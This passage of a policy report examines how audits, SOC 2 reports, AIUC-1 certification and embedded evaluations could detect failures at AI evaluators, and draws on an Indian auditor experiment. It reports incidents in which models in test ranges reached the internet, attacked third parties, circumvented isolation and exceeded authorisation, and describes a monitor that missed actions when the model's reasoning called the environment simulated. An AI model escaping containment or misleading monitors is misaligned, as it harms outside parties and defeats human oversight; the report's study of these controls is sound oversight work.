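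A SOC 2 report that covered the test ranges could have required Irregular to disclose the extent of the incidents, but only to its clients.

### Would a SOC 2 report on the developer have caught it?

An ordinary report on a developer's product would almost certainly have missed that Irregular's test range was online. It would have treated Irregular as just a vendor, and the auditor would have looked mainly at paperwork. Anthropic itself believed the range was offline, so its records would have supported the same mistake.

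The developer's monitoring would probably not have helped the auditor. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company relied largely on the configuration of the test environment and lacked several further layers of defence. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. An auditor could have confirmed that these reviews took place on schedule and recorded no exceptions, even though a small sample would nearly always have missed an event this rare.

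Even selecting the right transcript might not have been enough to catch the problem. Anthropic later tested a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents, but Anthropic built them afterwards, knowing what had gone wrong.

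An examination of a containment commitment would have been more likely to find the weakness, though not the open connection itself. The accountant would have looked for a control that checks whether a range is sealed, and could have reported its absence as a flaw in the design of the controls. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it needed a process for this check.

The carve-out method might also have helped if the cause was a misunderstanding. It would have required Anthropic to write down its assumption that Irregular was blocking internet access. If someone had shown that statement to Irregular's engineers, they might have objected that the range was online, but they would have agreed with it if they believed the range was offline.

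### Would a SOC 2 report on Irregular have caught it?

It might have, but only with an unusually well-chosen scope. Irregular's postmortem does not mention a SOC 2 report or any other independent report on its controls, and it is not established whether Irregular held one in 2026.

Such a report would most likely have covered the protection of clients' models and data. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a client's systems or leaked a client's data in these incidents. If that is right, an accountant could have given a clean and accurate opinion on data protection while models were attacking third parties from Irregular's network. Irregular says in its postmortem that most security systems protect an organisation from threats, and that few tools protect third parties from an AI model inside the organisation.

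If the ranges had been in scope, the auditor could have compared their network settings with the approved designs, but only for tests that had a written design. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing and varies the parameters between simulations, some of which need internet access. An auditor who found an open connection would therefore have needed a document showing that the test was supposed to be offline before calling it a fault.

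With such documents, an auditor would have had a fairly good chance of finding the fault, because it seems to have recurred. Anthropic's cases alone include one from January and at least one from April or later, and they span several scenarios. An auditor who inspected a reasonable number of ranges during that period would have had more than one chance to find an open one. Reading a sample of transcripts would have been much less likely to reveal the fault, because models so rarely used the connection.

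The auditor might also have examined Irregular's alerts. Irregular explains that monitoring is difficult in its work because models are supposed to attack things, so standard tools constantly flag legitimate activity. That is a fair objection to alerts based on a model's behavior, but a sealed range can use a simpler alert for any connection to an unapproved outside address, which is a fault whatever the model was trying to do. If Irregular had no such alert on the ranges it meant to seal, an auditor could have reported that as a design weakness without finding an incident.

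Network monitoring did work in another case that summer. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and some of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond what the institute had authorised. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. There had been 19 unauthorised events by the time of the alert, but the institute found the problem itself within days, whereas the January run in Irregular's environment went unnoticed until August.

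Timing would have limited the value of even a well-designed SOC 2 report. A Type 2 report covering the first half of 2026 would have reached clients after most or all of the known breaches. A report covering 2025 could have prevented them only if the same setting was already in use then and the auditor found it.

### Would a direct network test have caught it?

Testing the actual range shortly before the run would probably have caught the problem. In the Opus 4.7 case, the test machine had direct internet access, and a tester who tried to open an outside web page from it would have discovered this within minutes. The test would have worked under either explanation of the cause, because an open connection would have shown that the prompt's statement that there was none was false, whatever the two companies thought they had agreed.

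Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into its run, using credentials it found inside the exercise. A quick check from one machine could have missed this route. To find it, a tester would have had to check every machine in the range, using whatever access a model could acquire during the run.

Any result would also apply only to the range tested, on the day of the test. An outside auditor cannot be present for every two- or three-day round of testing, so the evaluator would have to run the check itself each time. The auditor would then repeat some of the checks and inspect the records of the rest.

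Anthropic now asks for something close to this. Every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards has to commit to practices that include verifying the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. By default, the sandbox is allowed no outside connection except to the model's own interface. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is none. Most of these rules are precise enough for an accountant to use as criteria, which is more than the industry had for containment before. Anthropic applies the same rules to its own tests, where it also found misconfigured sandboxes. Models had used the misconfigurations but had not breached any outside system.

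A simple connection test would have been much less useful against the Hugging Face incident, which began in OpenAI's own internal evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models circumvented controls that were supposed to isolate them. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Irregular's environment already had an open path. Someone who tried to load a web page from OpenAI's test machine might have failed and reasonably concluded that the environment was sealed.

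Under Anthropic's new practices, the model being tested tries to escape its test environment before the evaluation starts. It does this without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The trial can reveal weaknesses that a connection test would miss, but a model that fails to escape then may still find a way out over thousands of later runs.

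## Evidence on whether paid auditors report what they find

An auditor who finds an open firewall may not report it, because the client paying for the audit may prefer a clean report and can hire a different auditor next year. The effect of this pressure is hard to study because outsiders rarely know what an auditor saw. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers had independent engineers repeat the auditors' measurements and compared the results.

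### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gas, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with this system. It covered all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile factories, in two industrial regions.

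In the comparison group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
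- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks on a sample of the comparison plants. They found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The gap was wider for dust and soot in chimney gas, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the engineers found 59%.

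The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, unlike the engineers'. Comparison plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the researchers estimated the measurements cost, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the gap between the auditors' and engineers' compliance rates shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported fewer compliant readings at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

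Plants in the reformed group also polluted less than comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly. Part of the estimated reduction is due to a few extremely dirty comparison plants. Capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

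The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that change. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other, because paying auditors from a pool achieves little if a plant can still pick a lenient one, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work.

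### What carries over to AI audits

The same firms reported differently under different rules, which is the most useful finding for AI. Gujarat's regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, required technical degrees, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. False reports were common in the comparison group even though these safeguards applied to it. Illinois and California also regulate auditors' competence and independence, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

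Each part of the reform has a possible counterpart in AI auditing:

| Change in Gujarat | Counterpart for AI audits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator draws the auditor from a list of qualified firms | Few firms have the skills, and some already work for the developer |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Developers pay into a common fund | A few large companies would supply most of the money |
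| Repeat readings | A second team repeats a sample of the auditor's tests | The evaluator may have dismantled the test range |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus when the second team gets the same result | This suits a firewall check better than a judgment about the quality of red-teaming |

Pollution readings were easy to compare because both teams used standard methods at the same place in the plant. An auditor's statement that a range had no route to the internet is similarly easy to check, provided that a second tester can test the range before anyone changes it. But paying auditors when their judgments about red-teaming match a second expert's could encourage them to guess what that expert would say.

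AI evaluators may also have different motives from Gujarat's auditors. Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory review, so auditors risked little by filing a false one. Several AI evaluators are nonprofits that publish under their own names, and a false report could ruin them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

Honest reports reduced pollution in a state that punished polluters. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. The White House accord has no penalties, so a developer that received an honest but unfavourable report could leave the problem unfixed.

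A parallel experiment illustrates why consequences matter. Doubling government inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution, according to preliminary results in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for policymakers. The researchers explained that the threat of a sanction was still several steps removed from an inspection.

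### Credit ratings and company audits

Companies that issue bonds commonly pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay, although investors are the ones who rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

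Two agencies can honestly disagree because they use different methods, for example, but it is less obvious why honest disagreement would grow with the amount of business at stake. This evidence is still weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody assigned companies to agencies at random.

Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgments than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference predicted later downgrades. This suggests that staff less involved in selling may be more reliable, even when issuers pay the whole firm. The finding matters for AI because a consultancy may evaluate a developer through one division and do business with it through another.

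The United States reformed company audits in 2002 but still let companies pay their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted what other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed.

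This model adds outside checks without random assignment or a common fund. The Gujarat experiment cannot show how well checks would work on their own, because the researchers never tested them separately. However, auditors reported more accurately at comparison plants if engineers had recently checked another of their clients in that group, which Duflo and colleagues regard as tentative evidence that checks help.

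### The quality of SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 has the same conflict of interest, because the company under examination chooses and pays the accountant. The company also has an incentive to choose a fast accountant, since a customer may refuse to sign a contract until it sees a report. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in the market, and its press release is not evidence of how common poor reports are.

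The most detailed recent allegations concern Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. In March 2026, an anonymous former customer calling itself DeepDelver accused Delve of misleading hundreds of clients. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), DeepDelver alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used almost identical text and differed only in the client's name, logo and signature.

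Besides the accusations of copied wording, Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) describes claims that Delve supplied records of board meetings and tests that never took place, and wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review. DeepDelver also alleged that audit firms presented as American operated mainly from India and approved the reports without checking them.

Delve denies this. It says it supplies a platform for collecting information, that independent auditors issue the final reports, and that its templates help clients document their processes and are not pre-filled evidence. Blasting News' *Delve nella bufera* (2026) reports that Delve's chief executive called the allegations falsified and AI-generated. In May 2026, Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* described the situation as still unfolding, so the allegations are best treated as unproven.

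Matching text is weak evidence by itself, because small software companies often use the same cloud services and compliance software, and auditors use standard wording in their opinions. Writing the auditor's conclusions before the tests would be much more serious, because a Type 2 opinion depends on those tests.

A customer would have struggled to detect either problem from a single report, since repeated text becomes obvious only when someone compares many reports. Mondaq suggests treating it as a warning sign when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. Its commentators suspect practices like those alleged are not the norm, but acknowledge there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

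A developer that receives a SOC 2 report from a contracted evaluator has an advantage over an ordinary customer because it knows something about the tests it ordered. A template for software companies would cover passwords, laptops and customer data, but probably not a cyber range. If the report's system description could apply to any software company, the developer should ask the accountant which of the evaluator's systems the audit team examined, and when.

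### Who pays the AI evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for these evaluations. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers.

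Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly but says that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that both statements appeared in the same announcement. Anthropic explains that the work is too important and urgent to wait, and that no settled system exists for funding it.

Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR describes the relationship as promoting businesses' adoption of Anthropic's tools. An unfavourable evaluation could therefore hurt sales of products that Accenture is helping to promote. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address this potential conflict. Anthropic did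 not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, unless its joint business with Anthropic is too small to count as significant.

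The signatories' third condition would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture a fixed fee, but a fixed fee does not remove the incentive auditors had in Gujarat to please their clients, because a client can pay in full for an unwelcome report and then not renew the contract. A long contract that the developer cannot easily end would reduce this incentive.

None of this shows that Accenture will soften its findings. It is a large company with many other clients, and some of them may rely on its advice about AI. Faculty's staff may also work separately from the people who sell Anthropic's products, and the credit-rating evidence suggests that such separation can help. An outsider would need to know who sets the Faculty team's budget and bonuses to judge how separate it is.

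In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole could probably meet that standard, but a team within Accenture that worked mainly for Anthropic might not.

Anthropic has also begun to give employee-like access to METR, which avoids this problem by refusing payment from AI companies. The same policy would cover METR's review, with Redwood Research, of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. METR also assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, though METR approved the final text. A developer can therefore have some influence over an evaluator's wording without paying the evaluator.

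Personal ties are another concern. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close relationships with AI company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against potential bias. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

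Even an unpaid evaluator depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. An evaluator that objects may worry about losing access to the next model. The auditors assigned in Gujarat did not have this problem, because the plants were required to use them.

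### Pooled funding, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

A common fund would prevent a developer from withholding payment after an unfavourable report, but only a few companies could afford to supply most of the money. If five developers contributed equally to a voluntary fund, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. A compulsory levy would make such threats harder but would require legislation. Government funding would remove the companies' leverage, but officials could then pressure evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence.

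A fund would also need rules on who chooses the evaluator. Otherwise, developers could choose a lenient one and have the fund pay. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of audit firms could do similar work. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted legislation for independent verifiers. A random draw could assign a virology group to run a cyber-range test. Drawing only from qualified groups would prevent this but might leave two or three candidates, some with ties to the developer.

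Accreditation is meant to show which auditors are qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so that a firm qualified to audit information security would not automatically be qualified to assess biological risks. Such a programme could help a developer's auditor choose an expert and would be more informative than California's registry. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified and still filed false reports. Accreditation could also worsen the shortage of evaluators if its requirements are expensive to meet.

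Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, to supervise the auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This is the closest of the three remedies to Gujarat's repeat readings, provided that the nonprofit reruns some tests rather than only inspecting paperwork. To rerun them, it would need access to confidential models and test environments, which developers may be reluctant to give to another organisation.

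The body would also have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors. These would reduce the risk that auditors favour a past or future employer, but would also temporarily keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of the work.

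A larger market might ease the shortage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act partly because the act would create demand for independent verification and attract engineers and auditors to the field. Competition alone would not make the reports honest. Gujarat had a competitive market for environmental audits, and plants typically paid less than an honest audit would have cost. More verifiers would give a regulator better candidates to assign, but would also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one.

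Some of the strongest calls for auditor standards come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), whose firm provides the accredited services she discusses, argues in *Schellman CEO* that gaps in the White House accord would let two developers fulfil it with assessments of vastly different rigour. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

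Stricter qualifications could benefit established audit firms by keeping out competitors, but the prices in Gujarat are consistent with the concern about undercutting, and Desai's criticism of the accord is accurate. She recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality reviews. These measures would make a biased report easier to detect, but they would still let a developer choose and pay its own auditor.

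## Certification that joins a SOC 2 report to technical tests

Schellman, the audit firm that Desai leads, also works under AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or payment software. The standard combines an auditor's review with deliberate attacks on the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose business covers insurance, audits and certification for agents, launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the investors who provided AIUC's first $15 million included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. His investment would matter if AIUC assessed Anthropic or one of its competitors.

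### How a company gets the certificate

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, according to cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. They cover six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. One data control limits an agent to information relevant to its task, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. LatticeFlow lists nine security controls, including a testing programme in which qualified outsiders attack the system.

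Two organisations check the agent. An accredited auditor reviews its production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does these reviews. AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs written to make the agent misbehave), and issues the certificate. The auditor returns every year, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

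Auditors guide companies as well as inspect them. Schellman (2026) lists "certification guidance" among its services under the scheme, and Sensiba describes auditors working with companies throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. A company new to certification probably needs that help, but an auditor who has advised a client on closing a gap may be reluctant to conclude later that the gap is still open.

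AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, a customer-service AI company, while AIUC observed. Sensiba had full accreditation by November. Observing an audit tests an auditor's skill better than California's registry will, although Sensiba knew that AIUC was watching.

Quarterly testing suits agents because they change often. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board on banks' use of AI, lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, such as a different model version, an edited system prompt, an added tool or wider permissions. Without such a trigger, a company could replace its agent's model the day after a test and run the new version for almost three months before the next test.

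### One control, from requirement to test

Requirement D003 is to "restrict unsafe tool calls", in the wording of msaleme's *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page that promotes an open-source testing tool. AIUC's submission applies the requirement to an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. Suppose that a shop lets its agent refund up to $100:

| AIUC-1 reference | Kind of evidence | What it might be at the shop |
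|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Tool authorisation and validation settings | A list of the payment tools the agent may use, and a check on each request |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | A cap of $100 on each refund |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log of every request to the payment system |
| D003.4, a supplementary control | Human approval of sensitive actions | An employee's approval for each refund above $50 |
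| D004.1 | Independent test | A tester tries to obtain $500, open another customer's file, or make the agent take a decision outside its job |

A SOC 2 auditor could collect the first four kinds of evidence. The test can reveal gaps the auditor would miss, because settings can be correct but incomplete. If the shop capped cash refunds but forgot store credit, an auditor who inspected the refund tool would find nothing wrong, but a tester who asked for $500 in store credit would get it.

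An agent can also pass a test when the control is missing. It might refuse the $500 because its model is cautious, even though nobody set a cap, and the shop would lose money once someone found a more persuasive prompt. Similarly, a test in a cyber range can miss an open connection if the model happens not to use it. An auditor who reads the settings and a tester who attacks the agent can each catch what the other misses if they share their findings.

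AIUC recommends that the final report record the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. It leaves the institution that will use the agent to decide whether to deploy it.

It also advises relying on records of what an agent did and treating the model's written reasoning as unverified. Anthropic's monitor caught far less of the Mythos 5 incident when it could read the model's reasoning, which supports this advice.

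### The AICPA and AIUC offering

Bramwell reported that in October 2026 AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. The certification is still in a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy, AICPA's magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027.

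An accountant signs a SOC 2 opinion, whereas under AIUC-1 as it now operates, the auditor reports on the evidence and AIUC signs the certificate. Schellman and Sensiba offer both services, so one accounting firm could do the SOC 2 examination and the AIUC-1 review for the same client. It is unclear whether the accountant's opinion in the joint offering will cover AIUC's test results or the results will be presented alongside it.

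If the test results are presented alongside the auditor's opinion, the accountant is responsible for the conclusion about the SOC 2 controls, and AIUC is responsible for the separate conclusion about the tests. The company could even put the results in the optional section of a SOC 2 report that the auditor does not examine. This is honest as long as the report makes the division obvious, but a customer who sees an accountant's signature at the front may assume it covers the whole report.

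If the opinion covers the results, the accountant would have to vet AIUC's work like any other outside expert's. AIUC's objectivity would be the hardest thing to establish, because AIUC sells the certificate that depends on the results.

Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA argued in the Journal of Accountancy that accountants' credibility and skills leave them well placed to provide assurance on AI. Their experience with evidence and independence supports her argument, but under AIUC-1 they leave the test attacks to AIUC. If a joint report kept this division, readers would learn more about the product than from a SOC 2 report alone, but the accountant would not be responsible for the added test results.

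### KPMG's 900 tests

In August 2026, KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain AIUC-1 certification for one of its own agents. The agent, aIQ Capture, interviews KPMG's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. According to KPMG (2026), the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests, covering invented answers, conversations on high-risk subjects, unsafe content, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities.

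A reader can conclude that an outside organisation attacked a named product in several ways and, by KPMG's account, found nothing it considered serious. KPMG's announcement doesn't give a pass rate, a count of minor weaknesses or a breakdown of the 900 tests by type. If 850 of them checked for invented answers and ten tried prompt injection, the total would overstate the effort to hijack the agent.

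Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If all 900 tests resembled real use and none produced a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about one in 300 uses, at the usual 95% confidence level. Adversarial tests should provoke more failures than ordinary use does, so the actual rate could be much lower.

This may be enough for an agent that interviews accountants, because a person can correct a bad summary, but it would be too little for a model that can break into networks. If incidents occurred in about one run in 23,500, as in Anthropic's first search, a sample of 900 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one. Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that certification does not eliminate risk and that companies should match the amount of testing to an agent's authority and access.

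### Who chooses, who tests and who profits

Zeltser has doubts about the certificate's value, partly because the company seeking it can choose which agent, tools and data the audit covers. He writes that this is possible because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". For example, a shop might certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds.

AIUC seems to agree about what a good scope contains. Its submission defines an agent and recommends that an assessment cover the whole system, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and human approvals. It is unclear whether AIUC and its auditors refuse certificates to companies that propose a narrower scope. Until they know, buyers can follow Zeltser's advice to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

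His second complaint is that the company also chooses its auditor, as with SOC 2. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI software to auditors, announced its certificate with a statement from Desai, whose firm had audited it. She called the technical testing some of the most rigorous that Schellman's AI governance practice had seen. Desai may well be right, but an auditor who has praised a client in its publicity will find it awkward to criticise that client a year later.

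Zeltser considers AIUC's multiple roles the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings that bond issuers pay for.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses caused by the agents it certifies and insures. This is a better safeguard than credit-rating agencies have, since they do not repay investors when a bond they rated highly defaults.

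However, the incentive is weaker than it first appears. It does not apply when AIUC certifies an agent without insuring it. An insurer can also protect itself by charging more, capping payouts or excluding certain kinds of harm, none of which makes the agent safer. In a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer, other people would lose far more than AIUC. If claims data showed that certified agents caused fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, buyers would have evidence that the certificate indicates lower risk.

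Outsiders have some influence over the standard. AIUC develops it with a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders, many of whom presumably buy agents and would be harmed by a lax standard. But the consortium also includes companies with their own certificates to protect, such as KPMG, which joined when it received its certificate. Fieldguide holds a certificate and also supplies software for AIUC-1 audits. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security practices, contributes to the standard and lets certified companies display AIUC-1's mark in its public registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), so a registry entry is not an independent check on the certificate.

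### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for certifying an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to handle AI risks. The auditor asks, for example, whether someone is responsible for assessing a new agent and whether the assessment took place. According to Sensiba, the standard does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work. KPMG had been certified for nine months, since November 2025, when it announced the result of the attacks on aIQ Capture.

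The older standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has one advantage over AIUC-1 in that its certification bodies answer to separate accreditation bodies. The American organisation ANAB, for example, accredited Schellman. AIUC-1 has no equivalent outside check on AIUC.

Other certifiers are also adding product tests to their reviews of management. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution, which already certified companies under ISO/IEC 42001, introduced a performance assessment for finished applications such as chatbots and summarising tools. The assessment can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and free of abusive language, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

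### Guidelines for auditing model providers

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is the guidance closest to an audit of a frontier developer. It covers companies that develop, train and distribute models, and its procedures supplement SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports. An auditor obtains the provider's existing reports and confirms that their scope includes its training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The auditor also checks whether earlier findings were fixed and whether an independent auditor verified the fixes.

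For secure development, the auditor starts with a complete list of the models that the provider built or changed during the period, and checks it against training logs, code repositories and deployment records. The auditor then confirms that each model in a sample underwent adversarial testing before release. The auditor also checks whether red-teaming findings led to better safeguards.

Comparing lists addresses a problem Anthropic had in its own investigation, when its first search missed a set of relevant test runs. But the guidelines apply the comparison to models, and a developer could list every model and still miss some of the tests that outside firms ran on them. An auditor of outsourced testing would need to compare lists of test runs too, using both the contractor's records and the developer's.

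### Deployed agents and unreleased models

AIUC-1 and the British performance assessment examine products as customers use them, with safeguards on. Dangerous-capability tests often require safeguards to be off, as when SecureBio questioned GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards. A certified customer-service agent might refuse every question about viruses even though its underlying model could answer them all.

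AIUC argues in its submission that tests of the underlying model cannot show whether a deployed agent is under control. A developer also cannot use an agent's certificate as evidence about the model's most dangerous abilities.

The nearest domains in AIUC-1 are safety and society, but Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in both. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier could review how a developer decides which dangerous-capability tests to order, without measuring the capabilities themselves. An auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's procedures can establish that a model underwent adversarial testing, but weak and demanding tests might produce similar paperwork.

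None of these schemes would ordinarily verify that a contracted evaluator contains the models it tests, either. According to ElevenLabs, AIUC-1 covers the protection of the environment where a company deploys its agent, but a cyber range holds a model that nobody has deployed. The Cloud Security Alliance's scope check does not name outside test environments, so an auditor would have to add them. An evaluator that uses an agent to write reports could also get an AIUC-1 certificate for that agent and advertise the certificate to developers, even though nobody had inspected the evaluator's cyber ranges.

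The certification's method would be easier to apply to containment than the certificate itself. D003 combines evidence from settings and logs with an independent attempt to break the rule, and a containment standard could test a range's firewall the same way. The firm making that attempt would be another contractor with access to an unreleased model, so the developer would need evidence about that firm's test environment too.

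## Reviews in which outsiders work inside the developer

A developer can avoid handing an unreleased model to another firm by bringing the testers onto its premises. In a direct-access review, often called embedded evaluation, outsiders get access to a developer's internal systems, records and staff. They can read the code behind a safeguard and then try to defeat the safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI tried such reviews in 2026, but they gave reviewers different access and publication rights.

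### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each assigned one researcher to test that monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and had them work on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

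The researchers found several previously unknown weaknesses in the system. OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes when they published in October, so until someone retests the system, the only evidence that the fixes work is OpenAI's word.

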